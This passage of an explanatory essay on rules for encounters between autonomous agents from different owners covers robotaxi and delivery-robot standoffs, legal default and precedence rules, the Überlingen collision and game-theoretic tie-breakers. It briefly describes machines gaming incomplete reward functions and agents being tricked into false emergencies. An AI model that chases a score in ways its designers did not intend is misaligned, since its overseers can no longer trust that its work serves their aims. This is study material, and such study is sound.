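# Supplementary conduct rules for encounters between autonomous AI agents

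## Encounters that no agreed rule covers

Supplementary conduct rules govern how autonomous AI systems with different owners treat one another in situations that the ordinary rules of a shared place don't cover. The place may be a road, the sea, the air, orbit, a market or a body of computer code. These places already have rules, such as traffic codes, the collision regulations for ships and the terms of a stock exchange. People wrote most of these rules for other people, and could count on a driver, a captain or a clerk to improvise in situations the rules didn't cover. A delivery robot or a driverless taxi has no such person aboard. When it meets another company's machine, the two may have no instructions in common.

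### Two robots in a corridor

In a hypothetical case, two delivery robots meet halfway along an office building's service corridor that is only wide enough for one. A catering company's robot entered from the east end with lunches, and a parcel company's robot entered from the west end with documents. Each can wait, edge forward, or reverse to the door it came from. The building's rules limit robots to walking pace and require them to stop for people. The city's law on delivery robots covers pavements and crossings. Neither determines which robot goes first, and the two companies have never been in touch.

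Each robot is an *agent*: an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over time without a person approving each one. Each has a *principal*, the person, company or state it acts for. Here the principals are the caterer and the parcel company. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses both words in nearly the same way. It concedes that the line between an agent and a mere AI system is not always clear, though this hardly matters for the corridor.

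An *encounter* is a situation in which one agent's actions change what another can achieve, and no common operator directs both. The lack of a common operator makes encounters hard to resolve. In September 2026, at least a dozen Coco Robotics robots jammed a pavement in Chicago. The company explained in CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* that several robots had changed route at the same moment; the jam was over within minutes. Coco controlled every robot there, whereas in the corridor the caterer can order back only its own robot, without knowing whether the parcel company is giving the same order.

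The walking-pace limit is a *general rule*, one written for a whole setting. A *gap* is a point in an encounter at which the general rules give the agents no usable common instruction. Two robots may each have a clear instruction and still be in a gap if the instructions are incompatible. A *supplementary rule* applies only where the general rules leave a gap, and otherwise leaves them in force. "If two robots meet and cannot pass, the one nearer its own door reverses" would be a supplementary rule for the corridor. The pace limit and the duty to stop for people would still apply.

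Such a rule can take several forms. In the broadest sense, a rule is any instruction that ties an action to a situation. A law is a rule that a state makes and enforces through courts and police. A norm is a behaviour that members of a group expect of each other, whether or not it is written down, and they hold it against anyone who doesn't comply. A protocol is a technical standard for how agents find each other and exchange messages. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the term more broadly in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, for any rule or standard for how agents form relationships and interact. The narrower sense separates how agents communicate from how they should act. A shared protocol lets the lunch robot send "I am facing you and heading west" and the parcel robot read it, but the message format doesn't determine which of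 them reverses.

### Why such encounters are becoming common

Cars have faced versions of the corridor problem in Austin, Texas, where several companies run driverless taxis. Thompson (2025), in *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react*, describes a Tesla meeting a car from Waymo, the largest American operator, at a narrow opening in the road. The Tesla gave way after five minutes, and many people who saw the clip suspected that a human had intervened remotely.

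In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a standoff between a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a vehicle from Amazon's subsidiary Zoox. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) calls it the first three-way showdown. According to *誰會讓路？*, a report by the Chinese-language World Journal (世界新聞網), the Cybercab was behind a parked car on a small street with cars parked along both sides, heading the same way as the Waymo, which was in the open lane. The Zoox, coming from the other direction, reversed a little at a time until a parked car blocked it. The Waymo kept moving closer, although by then it seemed to have room to pass. The video ends before the standoff is resolved.

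About a week later, a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab, while a second Waymo came up behind the Cybercab. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) bases this account on a passenger's posts.

Passers-by film the meetings that go wrong, so these clips don't show how often meetings fail. The growth in the number of machines is easier to document. Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, counted about a dozen big American cities in August 2026 where driverless taxis are everyday technology, and about twenty more on Waymo's list. Tesla's robotaxi service passed 1,000 registered vehicles in Texas in late October, according to Alvarez. For pavements, Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* cites a forecast by the research firm Transforma Insights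 that the number of automated urban delivery vehicles worldwide will rise from 28,000 in 2025 to 559,000 in 2035. Such forecasts are uncertain, but even a fraction of that growth would matter, because meetings increase faster than the number of machines. If two fleets share the same streets and cross paths at random, the number of meetings between them is proportional to the product of their sizes, so doubling both fleets quadruples the meetings.

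Herger adds that the new encounters are awkward as well as frequent, because developers trained robotaxis to cope with erratic human drivers, and other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. Two coding agents with incompatible tasks can also meet in one codebase. Machines operated by different states meet too, as when a Russian fighter and an American drone collided over the Black Sea in 2023.

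### Five kinds of gap

General rules can fail a pair of agents in five ways. The simplest is that no rule addresses the situation, as in the corridor example. In March 2025 the Moscow traffic police accused a delivery robot's owner, a company in the Yandex group, of deliberately obstructing a pavement, an offence that carried a fine of 300,000 roubles. Афиша Daily's *В Москве ГАИ попыталась оштрафовать робота-курьера на 300 000 рублей* reports that the court sided with the company, holding that delivery robots are not vehicles as the law defines them, and that a higher court let the decision stand. On that reading, right-of-way rules for vehicles do not apply when two such robots meet. More than twenty American states class the robots as pedestrians, according to Engadget, but this helps little because traffic law, despite its many rules on pedestrians and cars, has hardly any on which of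 two pedestrians steps aside.

Other rules address the situation but assume a human is present, such as a lookout on a ship's bridge or a driver who can make eye contact with another driver. San Francisco's police could not cite driverless cars under the ordinary procedure because it requires an officer to notify a driver. Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* describes California's response. Since July 2026, an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must pass to the state's motor vehicle department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the incident threatened injury. This helps police enforce traffic rules but does not replace the nod or wave that two drivers on a narrow street use to decide who goes first.

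A third kind of gap is vagueness, where two agents can follow the same rule and still do incompatible things. Waymo's cars call for remote guidance when they find a traffic light out of order. When a whole section of a city lost power, the calls overwhelmed the staff. In Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), a lawyer for the company concluded that a car must sometimes proceed without an answer, treating the junction as a four-way stop and yielding appropriately. Most human drivers need no more detail than "appropriately", but two engineering teams could reasonably turn it into quite different waiting times and distances.

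Rules can also conflict. In December 2025 two Waymos touched on a residential street in San Francisco, a third pulled up against them, and all three stayed put. MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood* offers the guess that they stayed because one car would have had to reverse a few feet up a one-way road, which is illegal. If that is right, the duty to clear the road conflicted with the ban on reversing, and the cars had no way to rank the two. Waymo's cars may instead wait for an employee after any contact. One operator ran all three cars, so this was not an encounter in the strict sense, but cars from three companies would have faced the same two rules.

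The last and least obvious kind of encounter is one where a good rule exists and an agent follows it, but cannot find out whether the other agent does. In a small experiment on this problem, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American practice of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. A second model described traffic scenes to both, and each chose what to do. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The emergency vehicle would have got through if both models had followed the same convention, whichever it was. The models are several generations old, and a better one might adapt to what the car beside it is doing. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to shrink as models improve, except where there is no time or no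 channel to communicate. But another rule would not have helped these two models, because each already had one and lacked a way to tell which the other had.

A single encounter can involve more than one of these gaps, or a gap that appears only after someone has broken a clear rule. In the November standoff in Austin, one Waymo broke a clear rule about lanes. That rule determines who was at fault, but not the order in which the three cars should get out.

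### Payoffs, equilibria and common knowledge

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the robots' difficulty precisely. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for an agent, or for the principal it acts for. It counts everything that affects them, including minutes lost, battery used, the risk of a scratch, and the wages of whoever has to sort out the problem.

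An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. The corridor has two obvious equilibria. In one, the lunch robot advances and the parcel robot reverses; in the other, they swap roles. If the parcel robot is reversing, the lunch robot does best to advance, and if the lunch robot is certain not to reverse, the parcel robot does better to reverse than to wait indefinitely. Both robots standing still forever is not an equilibrium, because either would gain by reversing. A standoff can still last a long time, because each robot would gain even more if the other reversed first.

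A *coordination problem* is a situation with several equilibria in which every party does better if all settle on the same one. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a pure example, since either side works if everyone uses it, but a mixture causes fatal crashes. A *conflict of interest* exists where the parties rank the outcomes differently. The corridor involves both, since both companies prefer any order of passing to a jam, but each prefers its own robot to go first. Hammond and colleagues draw the same distinction between failures to cooperate, calling them miscoordination when the agents share a goal and conflict when their goals differ. They place two driverless cars on one road close to the shared-goal end, because a crash would harm both far more than either could gain by getting slightly ahead. That is reasonable for crashes, but a standoff does less harm, so the wish to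 go first matters relatively more.

A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This requires more than each robot having the rule. Suppose the building manager emails both companies that westbound robots go first. The lunch robot is westbound and has the rule, but its designers don't know whether the parcel company read the email, so they have it slow down to be safe. The parcel robot also has the rule and would reverse, but it sees the lunch robot slowing down as if to give way, so both robots stall. The rule would come close to being common knowledge if every robot had to scan a code containing it to get through the corridor doors. Each robot would then have the rule and could tell from the other's presence that the other had it too.

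### Why good behaviour by each agent is not enough

Even careful robots can need supplementary rules for meeting each other. In October 2026, two delivery robots met bumper to bumper on a narrow pavement in Balashikha, outside Moscow. According to *Первая авария будущего*, a report in the local newspaper Подмосковье сегодня, both programs had tried to yield at the same moment, and there was no room for the manoeuvre. 360.ru's *Роботы-доставщики заблокировали друг другу путь на узкой дорожке*, on a similar meeting a month later, suggests that robots can also block each other because each registers the other as an obstacle and stops to avoid a collision, which leaves both in the way.

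Stopping usually works for a robot, because most of what it meets, such as people, dogs and ordinary cars, will move on. Infobae's *Cybercab vs. Waymo* (2026) describes footage Tesla released in which one Tesla robotaxi halts while a Waymo swings wide into its lane, and another brakes at night for a merging Avride car. Braking was enough in both cases because the other car kept going. Bindley's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that a Waymo arriving at a stop sign together with another car used to wait for it to go, but that Waymos have since become more assertive. Either approach works tolerably with a human driver, but two self-driving cars could both wait under the old approach or both go under the new one.

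Hammond and colleagues give the general reason. In a two-player game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build a strong player without knowing whom it will face. There is no such guarantee when the parties gain by coordinating. The right move then depends on what the other party does, so a designer cannot find it by working on one robot alone.

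Safety statistics do not capture this either. Domonoske reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymos were in crashes 68% less often than human drivers, but a standoff without contact does not count as a crash. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) makes the general point that good effects from individual components need not produce a good effect for the whole system.

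Some of the trouble comes from bad driving and will go away as driving improves. If the Waymo in the three-way standoff had room to pass, a better driver would have passed. Remote staff can resolve many of the remaining cases, but operators at two different companies face the same problem as the robots unless they can talk to each other. The rest of the cases need tests with both parties present, which hardly anyone runs. In a 2025 essay for the peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva observe that AI laboratories mostly evaluate their agents in-house, and that no framework requires or even enables them to test their agents against each other's. They want neutral test environments and a set of behavioural norms between agents.

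Researchers agree less on where such norms should come from. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) take shipping, with its tracking systems and treaties, as a model. They think trusting agents to interact safely unaided is as misguided as expecting thousands of unregulated ships to organise their own lanes. Li and colleagues consider it impractical to design coordination in advance for agents that different parties build and deploy independently. They would have the agents start with simple protocols and revise them through experience with one another, which in the corridor example would mean many late lunches while the agents learned.

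## How law fills silences and ranks competing rules

Lawyers have dealt with missing instructions far longer than engineers have. Nearly every contract leaves things out, because nobody foresees everything and writing it all down would cost more than most deals are worth. When buyers and sellers end up in court over something they left out, a judge supplies the missing term. Courts and legislatures have developed many such terms, as well as rules for choosing between conflicting instructions. These terms and rules were made to settle disputes after the fact, but two robots that meet in a corridor need an answer immediately.

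### Default rules

A *default rule* applies unless the parties have agreed on something else. Under American sales law, a seller who promised goods without naming a date must deliver within a reasonable time, but the buyer and seller can agree on any date. Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *Default Rule Project*, call this part of contract law residual because it supplies only the terms the parties leave out.

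Most modern work on the subject starts from *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, a 1989 article by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. *Contract Law* (2018), a case comment in the Harvard Law Review, summarizes their two main categories. A *majoritarian default* supplies the term most parties would have wanted, while a *penalty default* supplies one most parties would not have wanted. A penalty default gives a party that dislikes it a reason to ask for a different term, and in asking, that party may reveal something the other side needs to know.

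Suppose one hotel chain's purchasing agent buys 400 surplus chairs from another's at $30 each, and neither agent mentions a delivery date. Suppose also that in 100 such deals, 80 pairs would have chosen two weeks and 20 would have chosen two months, and that adding a term costs $5. If the default is two weeks, the 20 pairs who want two months spend $100 in total. If the default is two months, the other 80 spend $400. The majoritarian default, meaning the one most pairs would choose, is cheaper here, but the majority's preference is only a rough guide. If the 20 pairs were small firms that had to pay a lawyer $50 to change a term, the two-week default would cost them $1,000, so the two-month default would be better even though fewer pairs want it.

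Now suppose the buyer needs the chairs for a conference and would lose $8,000 if they came late, while an ordinary buyer would lose $200. The buying agent has a reason not to mention the conference, since the seller might charge more for the risk. If the default rule makes the seller pay every loss from lateness, a buyer who stays quiet gets full cover at the ordinary price, and the seller, unaware of the larger risk, sends the chairs by the ordinary van. If the default instead limits the seller's liability to ordinary losses unless the buyer has disclosed larger ones, staying quiet leaves $7,800 uncovered. With a one-in-ten chance of lateness, that is an expected loss of $780, so the buyer does better to mention the conference and pay, say, $300 for a guaranteed delivery slot.

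Ayres and Gertner found the same structure in *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A carrier delivered a broken mill shaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused the miller's claim for lost profits because the carrier had no notice that a delay would cause them.

The better default depends on why the gap exists. If the parties left a term out because writing it cost too much, a majoritarian default saves them the expense. If one party left it out to profit from the silence, a penalty default removes that profit. Penalty defaults also suit terms that the parties can supply far more easily than a court can. American courts will fill in a missing price or date, but they will not enforce a sale beyond the quantity stated in writing. Ayres and Gertner explained that the parties can write down a quantity in a moment, while a judge would have to guess it.

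By that reasoning, software agents deserve harsher defaults than people do. An agent can add a delivery date in a fraction of a second, so a marketplace could reject any order without one. But two robots that are already blocking each other and have no way to communicate cannot respond to a penalty by bargaining. They need a default that they can follow as it stands, such as "the robot nearer its own door reverses". A penalty could still influence their owners beforehand. If the building charged both companies $50 for every minute of a jam, they would soon contact each other to arrange how to settle one.

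### Objections to defaults

Scholars still disagree about whether penalty defaults exist. Posner (2006) denied it in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, and the *Hadley* rule can be read as a majoritarian default, since most customers lose little from a delay and wouldn't pay for more cover. In the same symposium (*Florida State University Law Review*, Volume 33, Number 3), Ayres replied that penalty defaults do exist and should. He was also answering the economist Eric Maskin, whom he read as claiming that they are inefficient.

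A more practical difficulty is that the party with the secret may keep it anyway. A buyer who reveals an unusual risk no longer gets the price ordinary customers pay. In the chair example, the buying agent would stay silent if it expected the seller to add $900 to the bill, since its uncovered risk is worth only $780. A penalty default therefore works best where the seller has competitors.

A weakness of majoritarian defaults is that parties may end up with a term they would not have chosen if opting out is burdensome. Omri Ben-Shahar and John Pottow discussed this stickiness in the 2006 symposium. According to *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012), scholars had written hundreds of articles on what defaults should contain but neglected how parties may contract around them. How to opt out is a pressing design question for machines. If the lunch robot's designers treat two flashes of a headlight as an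 agreement to swap the order of passing, and the parcel robot's designers treat them as a fault, the robots no longer share a rule on who passes first, which the default alone would have given them.

Stone (2026), in *Democratic Defaults*, judges defaults by what justice between the parties demands rather than by preferences or costs, and accepts that the answer is often uncertain enough to leave them considerable latitude. The two approaches can give different answers in the corridor. Making the caterer's robot reverse every time might minimise the total delay if it reverses faster than the other robot, but the caterer could fairly ask why its lunches should always be the ones delayed.

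The objection that matters most for autonomous agents is that many supposed default rules are too vague to follow. Curtis Bridgeman, also writing in the symposium, reported Schwartz and Scott's view that contract law has very few real default rules, and that most of what are called default rules are vague standards that do more harm than good. One example is "a reasonable time" for delivery. An agent buying 400 chairs has to book a loading bay long before a judge could decide whether three weeks was reasonable.

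Several proposals aim to answer legal questions about agents sooner. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, complain that courts answer such questions slowly and in retrospect, if at all. They would register each agent under an identified legal person and attach machine-readable legal instruments to it, which software would check whenever the agent acts. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, would add a way of settling disputes at machine speed. Two agents could use either system to check quickly whether a date is reasonable, but only after someone has decided what counts as reasonable.

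### What silence means

A default helps only where somebody anticipated the situation and wrote one. A *closure rule* covers everything that nobody wrote about, either by letting an agent do whatever no rule forbids or by letting it do only what some rule permits.

International law's best-known closure rule comes from a collision on the high seas in August 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* ran into a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. France objected that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it had jurisdiction unless France could point to a rule against it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice divided six to six, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court held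 that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed, which lawyers have since shortened to "what is not forbidden is permitted".

States disliked the result and wrote the missing rule into treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982, under which only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state may prosecute after such a collision. In 2010 Bruno Simma, a judge of the International Court of Justice, criticized the principle as an old, tired view of international law. He thought the law could be silent on an act without permitting it.

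Computer security settled on the opposite rule. In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that a system refuse access unless someone has granted it, because an administrator's mistakes are then easier to notice. If the administrator forgets to grant a permission, a user with a legitimate need is refused and complains. If the system instead allows everything except what is on a list, and the administrator leaves something off the list, an intruder gets in and has no reason to complain. Firewalls and cloud services now commonly deny access by default.

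Neither closure rule gets the robots past each other in the corridor. If they may do anything that no rule forbids, each may wait, edge forward or reverse, and choosing is as hard as before. If they may do only what some rule permits, and no rule mentions meeting another robot, both must stop where they are. In computing, refusing a request usually leaves the file unchanged, but a robot that refuses to move blocks the corridor. Read strictly, the second rule would also forbid standing there, since no rule permits that either.

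Closure rules sort acts into allowed and disallowed without regard to which robot is acting, so both robots get the same answer, but in the corridor they need different ones. A closure rule gives every act a legal status, so a lawyer might say it leaves no gap, but the robots still have no common instruction they can use.

Deny-by-default can work better if it applies at the corridor entrance. The rule "No robot enters unless it has confirmation that the corridor is empty" would prevent the meeting altogether. Railways have long run single-track lines this way. Each stretch of track has one token, and a driver may not enter without it. Waiting outside takes a few minutes, whereas meeting inside may prevent the whole morning's deliveries. The method requires someone to issue the token, and it does not help robots already inside.

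### Standards that catch the remainder

Between a detailed rule and a blanket closure rule lies the *open standard*, a duty whose content someone has to work out from the circumstances. The duty to take reasonable care is one. (The phrase has nothing to do with open technical standards in software.)

The international collision regulations of 1972 contain dozens of rules on lights, signals and which ship gives way, and Rule 2 covers situations the others don't address. It holds a ship's owner, master and crew responsible for neglecting "any precaution which may be required by the ordinary practice of seamen", a standard sailors usually call good seamanship. It also allows a ship to depart from the other rules when special circumstances make that necessary to avoid immediate danger.

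The regulations for preventing collisions at sea contain no separate procedure for meetings of three ships. When the paths of two power-driven ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side gives way, and the other keeps its course and speed. If a third ship is present, a captain may have to hold course for the ship on the left and turn for the ship on the right at the same time. Captains handle this by slowing down early, talking by radio or making a turn that suits both neighbours. If they collide anyway, a court hears from experienced mariners about what a competent captain would have done.

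Programming that into a ship without a crew is difficult because the standard refers to a practice learned from training, experience and old court judgments, which doesn't specify distances or speeds. Unmanned ships also have no ordinary practice of their own, and what is prudent for a captain who can see and radio a nearby ship may not be prudent for a machine that does neither. The exception for immediate danger is also difficult to program, because a ship must invoke it early enough to avoid a collision but not so early that it becomes unpredictable to everyone relying on the ordinary rules.

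Interpreting vague rules has become less of an obstacle, since language models can now apply them sensibly to many situations. Getting separately built models to interpret a rule the same way is harder. Suppose that, in a given situation, nine out of ten navigation systems take good seamanship to mean slowing down, and the tenth takes it to mean turning early. Two systems picked at random will then agree in 82% of their meetings (0.9² + 0.1²) and differ in the other 18%.

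How often a situation recurs is a rough test of whether to replace a standard with a rule. Louis Kaplow argued in the 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are worth writing for situations that keep recurring. By this test, a corridor meeting that happens six times a day deserves a rule, while a rare case, such as a meeting in a corridor with a burst pipe, can be left to the robots' judgment if they are capable of it.

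### Which rule prevails

As the number of rules grows, more of them overlap. A *precedence rule* determines which of two applicable rules prevails, and legal systems around the world rely on the same three. A specific rule prevails over a general one (*lex specialis*), because whoever wrote it was probably thinking of the case at hand. A higher-ranking rule prevails over a lower-ranking one (*lex superior*), as a constitution does over a statute. A later rule prevails over an earlier one (*lex posterior*), because lawmakers may change their minds. When these precedence rules conflict, the higher-ranking rule usually prevails even if it is older or more general, and an earlier specific rule normally prevails over a later general one.

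The maxims are less mechanical than they sound. One rule is clearly more specific than another only if every case under the first also falls under the second. "Delivery robots must stop for wheelchairs" is more specific than "robots must stop for people". Suppose the building gives eastbound robots priority in the corridor, the city requires that robots carrying hot food go first, and the eastbound parcel robot meets the lunch robot, which is carrying hot food. The building's rule is narrower in direction and place, and the city's is narrower in cargo, so neither is more specific overall. If the building's rule is newer, the parcel robot has priority by date and the lunch robot by rank. Rank prevails over date, so the lunch robot should go first, provided that both robots have both rules and know that the city outranks the building. If two trade associations of equal standing had written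 the rules, the robots would have had to compare dates.

Computer systems often avoid these judgments by deciding beforehand which rule prevails. A typical firewall checks each connection against a list from the top and applies the first rule that matches. Access-control languages such as XACML let an administrator choose how to combine conflicting rules, for example by having any refusal override any permission. These methods always give an answer, but they depend on a single administrator who controls the rules, and an encounter between two companies' agents has no such person.

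### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing cargo plane collided above Überlingen in southern Germany after their crews followed incompatible instructions. All 71 people aboard the two planes died, most of them schoolchildren.

The Tupolev and the Boeing were both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. Their controller, in Zurich, was working two radar stations alone, with part of the equipment disabled for maintenance, and he noticed the danger late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate their advice so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller, whose equipment did not display this advice, repeated his instruction to the Tupolev after another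 seven seconds. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, and the Boeing's crew followed their system's advice and descended too. Eight seconds before impact, the Tupolev's system called for a steeper climb. The aircraft collided at just under 35,000 feet.

The usual maxims would not have settled which instruction the crew should follow. The warning system was the more specific source, since it existed only for imminent collisions. The controller was arguably the higher authority, since pilots must ordinarily follow a controller's clearances. The most recent instruction came from the system, then the controller, then the system again within half a minute, and two pilots in the dark could hardly have resolved the conflict by legal reasoning.

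Written guidance did not settle it either. The Tupolev operator's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and the onboard system as an additional aid. Germany's accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the international and national rules and the instructions from manufacturers and airlines had been inconsistent, incomplete and partly contradictory. They listed the controller's late intervention and the Tupolev crew's departure from the system's advice as immediate causes, and the confused rules as a systemic cause.

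In game theory, this is called a coordination problem. If both crews had followed their onboard systems, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had given the controller priority, the Boeing would probably have stayed level, since he had given it no instruction, and the Tupolev would have passed about a thousand feet below. Either rule would have worked if both crews had used it, but they collided because the Boeing's crew followed its onboard system and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

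In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction against the onboard system's advice. Violent manoeuvring injured about a hundred people. Eleven days after Überlingen, Japanese investigators called on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, to make clear that the system's advice takes precedence over the controller's.

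The organisation changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow the system's advice even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre against it. Once a pilot reports such advice, the controller stops trying to alter the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. This second change matters as much as the first because it removes the competing instruction. Engineers later improved the system's ability to reverse its advice when the other aircraft moves the wrong way. Warnings of a stall or of ground ahead still take priority over collision advice, because pilots can't wait for the other aircraft to pass before responding to either danger.

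### Incomplete contracts with machines

AI safety researchers have borrowed the lawyers' account of gaps, mostly to describe how a machine relates to the people it serves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a contract to a reward function, the formula that scores a machine's behaviour during training. Designers leave things out of reward functions, as drafters do with contracts, and the machine may then pursue a high score in ways nobody wanted. The ideal remedy would be what economists call a complete contingent contract, which specifies the right behaviour in every possible circumstance. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), summarising their argument, notes that attempts at such contracts turn out complex and strange.

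People can rely on incomplete contracts because customs, courts and shared expectations fill the gaps. A removal worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract doesn't mention it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on machines that can replicate how people use social norms and institutions to interpret incomplete contracts.

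The analogy explains why adding instructions one by one will never be enough, but it only partly applies to encounters between agents. An employer and a worker have a contract with gaps to fill and shared customs. The caterer and the parcel company have no contract, and their robots may have learned different customs.

Agents that trade do have contracts, and in July 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting to cover them. A model law has no force until a state enacts it. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains how the law treats unexpected actions. Suppose a hotel chain's buying agent orders 4,000 chairs instead of 400. Article 7 attributes the order to the party identified by a procedure the parties agreed on or, if that doesn't apply, to whoever uses the system to place orders. The hotel chain cannot disown the order merely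 because it was unexpected.

Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, however, Article 8 bars the seller from relying on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the buyer did not expect it. An order for 4,000 chairs from a chain with 300 rooms would probably meet both conditions. An order for 440 would probably fail the second, so the buyer would have to accept the 40 extra chairs.

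This default is majoritarian in spirit, since UNCITRAL ties it to reasonable expectations and fair dealing and starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of its output. UNCITRAL's official text puts all of article 8 in square brackets to mark it as optional for states. Some of those involved in the drafting thought a separate provision was unnecessary, or even harmful where it might disturb national contract law. The article's second condition depends on what the seller knew, but when both parties use agents, the seller's staff may never have looked at the order. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on how to establish a party's state of mind in such cases, perhaps from how the system was designed, but left the matter to judges.

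The Model Law would not supply the missing delivery date either. Its general principles settle questions it leaves open, but only on matters it governs, and delivery dates belong to ordinary contract law.

Adoption may take a while. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, UNCITRAL's older model law on electronic commerce has reached over 100 jurisdictions, and a new Commonwealth text is meant to help the later model laws follow. Companies can write the rules into their contracts without waiting for a legislature. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

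Under their draft, whether an outcome counts as "unexpected" can depend on which of three tests the companies choose: whether the action falls outside the purposes stated in the contract, whether the parties could reasonably have expected it, or whether it deviates from the settings the agent's user chose. Suppose the contract lets the agents trade furniture at any price, but the buyer has set a limit of $35 a chair and its agent pays $38 during a shortage. The purchase is expected under the contract's purposes but unexpected under the user's settings, and the parties may still need a judge to decide whether they could reasonably have expected it.

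### A ranking of rules for agents

In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) also apply precedence to the design of agents themselves. They propose that an agent check every consequential action against four layers of rules. From highest to lowest, these are global rules for all of an organisation's agents, workflow rules for one process, agent rules for one role, and situational rules that apply only during a temporary condition, such as a security incident. An action must satisfy all four layers, and if layers conflict, the higher one prevails. After checking, the agent proceeds, corrects its plan or passes the decision to a person.

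The test of the scheme used a supermarket supply chain in which four agents forecast demand, order stock, deal with suppliers and refill warehouses. A workflow rule required human approval for orders above $10,000, so the ordering agent had to ask before spending $45,000. A situational rule sent every change of supplier to a person during a disruption. Across four scenarios with ten runs each, the agents decided correctly 38 times out of 40, and the check added about 0.65 seconds per action. In both failures, the request was worded ambiguously, and the agent found the right rules but reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion.

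The test covered only forty runs in one workflow and barely exercised the ranking of the rules. Most of the rules limited what an agent could do without approval, and an agent can obey all such limits at once by holding back and asking. Conflict becomes unavoidable when one rule requires an act that another forbids, such as a duty to clear the corridor and a ban on reversing. The situational rule in the test only made the agents more cautious, so it never had to override a higher-ranked rule.

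The Überlingen collision suggests the ranking could be the wrong way round for emergencies. Aviation authorities gave the narrow, temporary warning precedence over the controller's general authority, whereas in the four-layer scheme a temporary rule yields to everything above it. Designers could write exceptions into the global layer, but only for emergencies they had foreseen. Bandara and colleagues want organisation-wide limits to be impossible to override, which is a sensible precaution in case someone tricks an agent into seeing an emergency. In a real emergency, however, those limits could stop the agent from acting in time if the person who must give approval is unavailable.

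The hierarchy also covers only one organisation. Bandara and colleagues leave conflicts between agents under different rules to future work, which they suggest could build on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, and on the way organisations refer disputes upwards. In the corridor, the highest rules for each robot would be its own company's global rules, and neither company outranks the other.

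## Rules that break ties between similar agents

The two companies' robots can still pass each other if both use the same difference between them, such as their directions of travel, to decide which goes first. This kind of rule is called a *tie-breaker*. Simple game theory shows that a tie-breaker can be very useful even if it is completely arbitrary.

### The corridor in numbers

Suppose each robot chooses once between going and waiting, and a waiting robot reverses if the other comes towards it. The payoffs are as follows, with the lunch robot's first in each cell.

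| | Parcel robot goes | Parcel robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Lunch robot goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Lunch robot waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If nothing distinguishes the robots, two competent design teams will probably choose the same rule. The robots collide if that rule is "always go" and jam if it is "always wait", although either could then gain by going. The only equilibrium in which both robots behave alike is a random one, where each goes with some probability *p*. Against such a robot, going yields 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* on average, and waiting yields *p*. Neither choice is better in equilibrium, so 2 − 12*p* = *p*, and *p* is 2/13, or about 15%.

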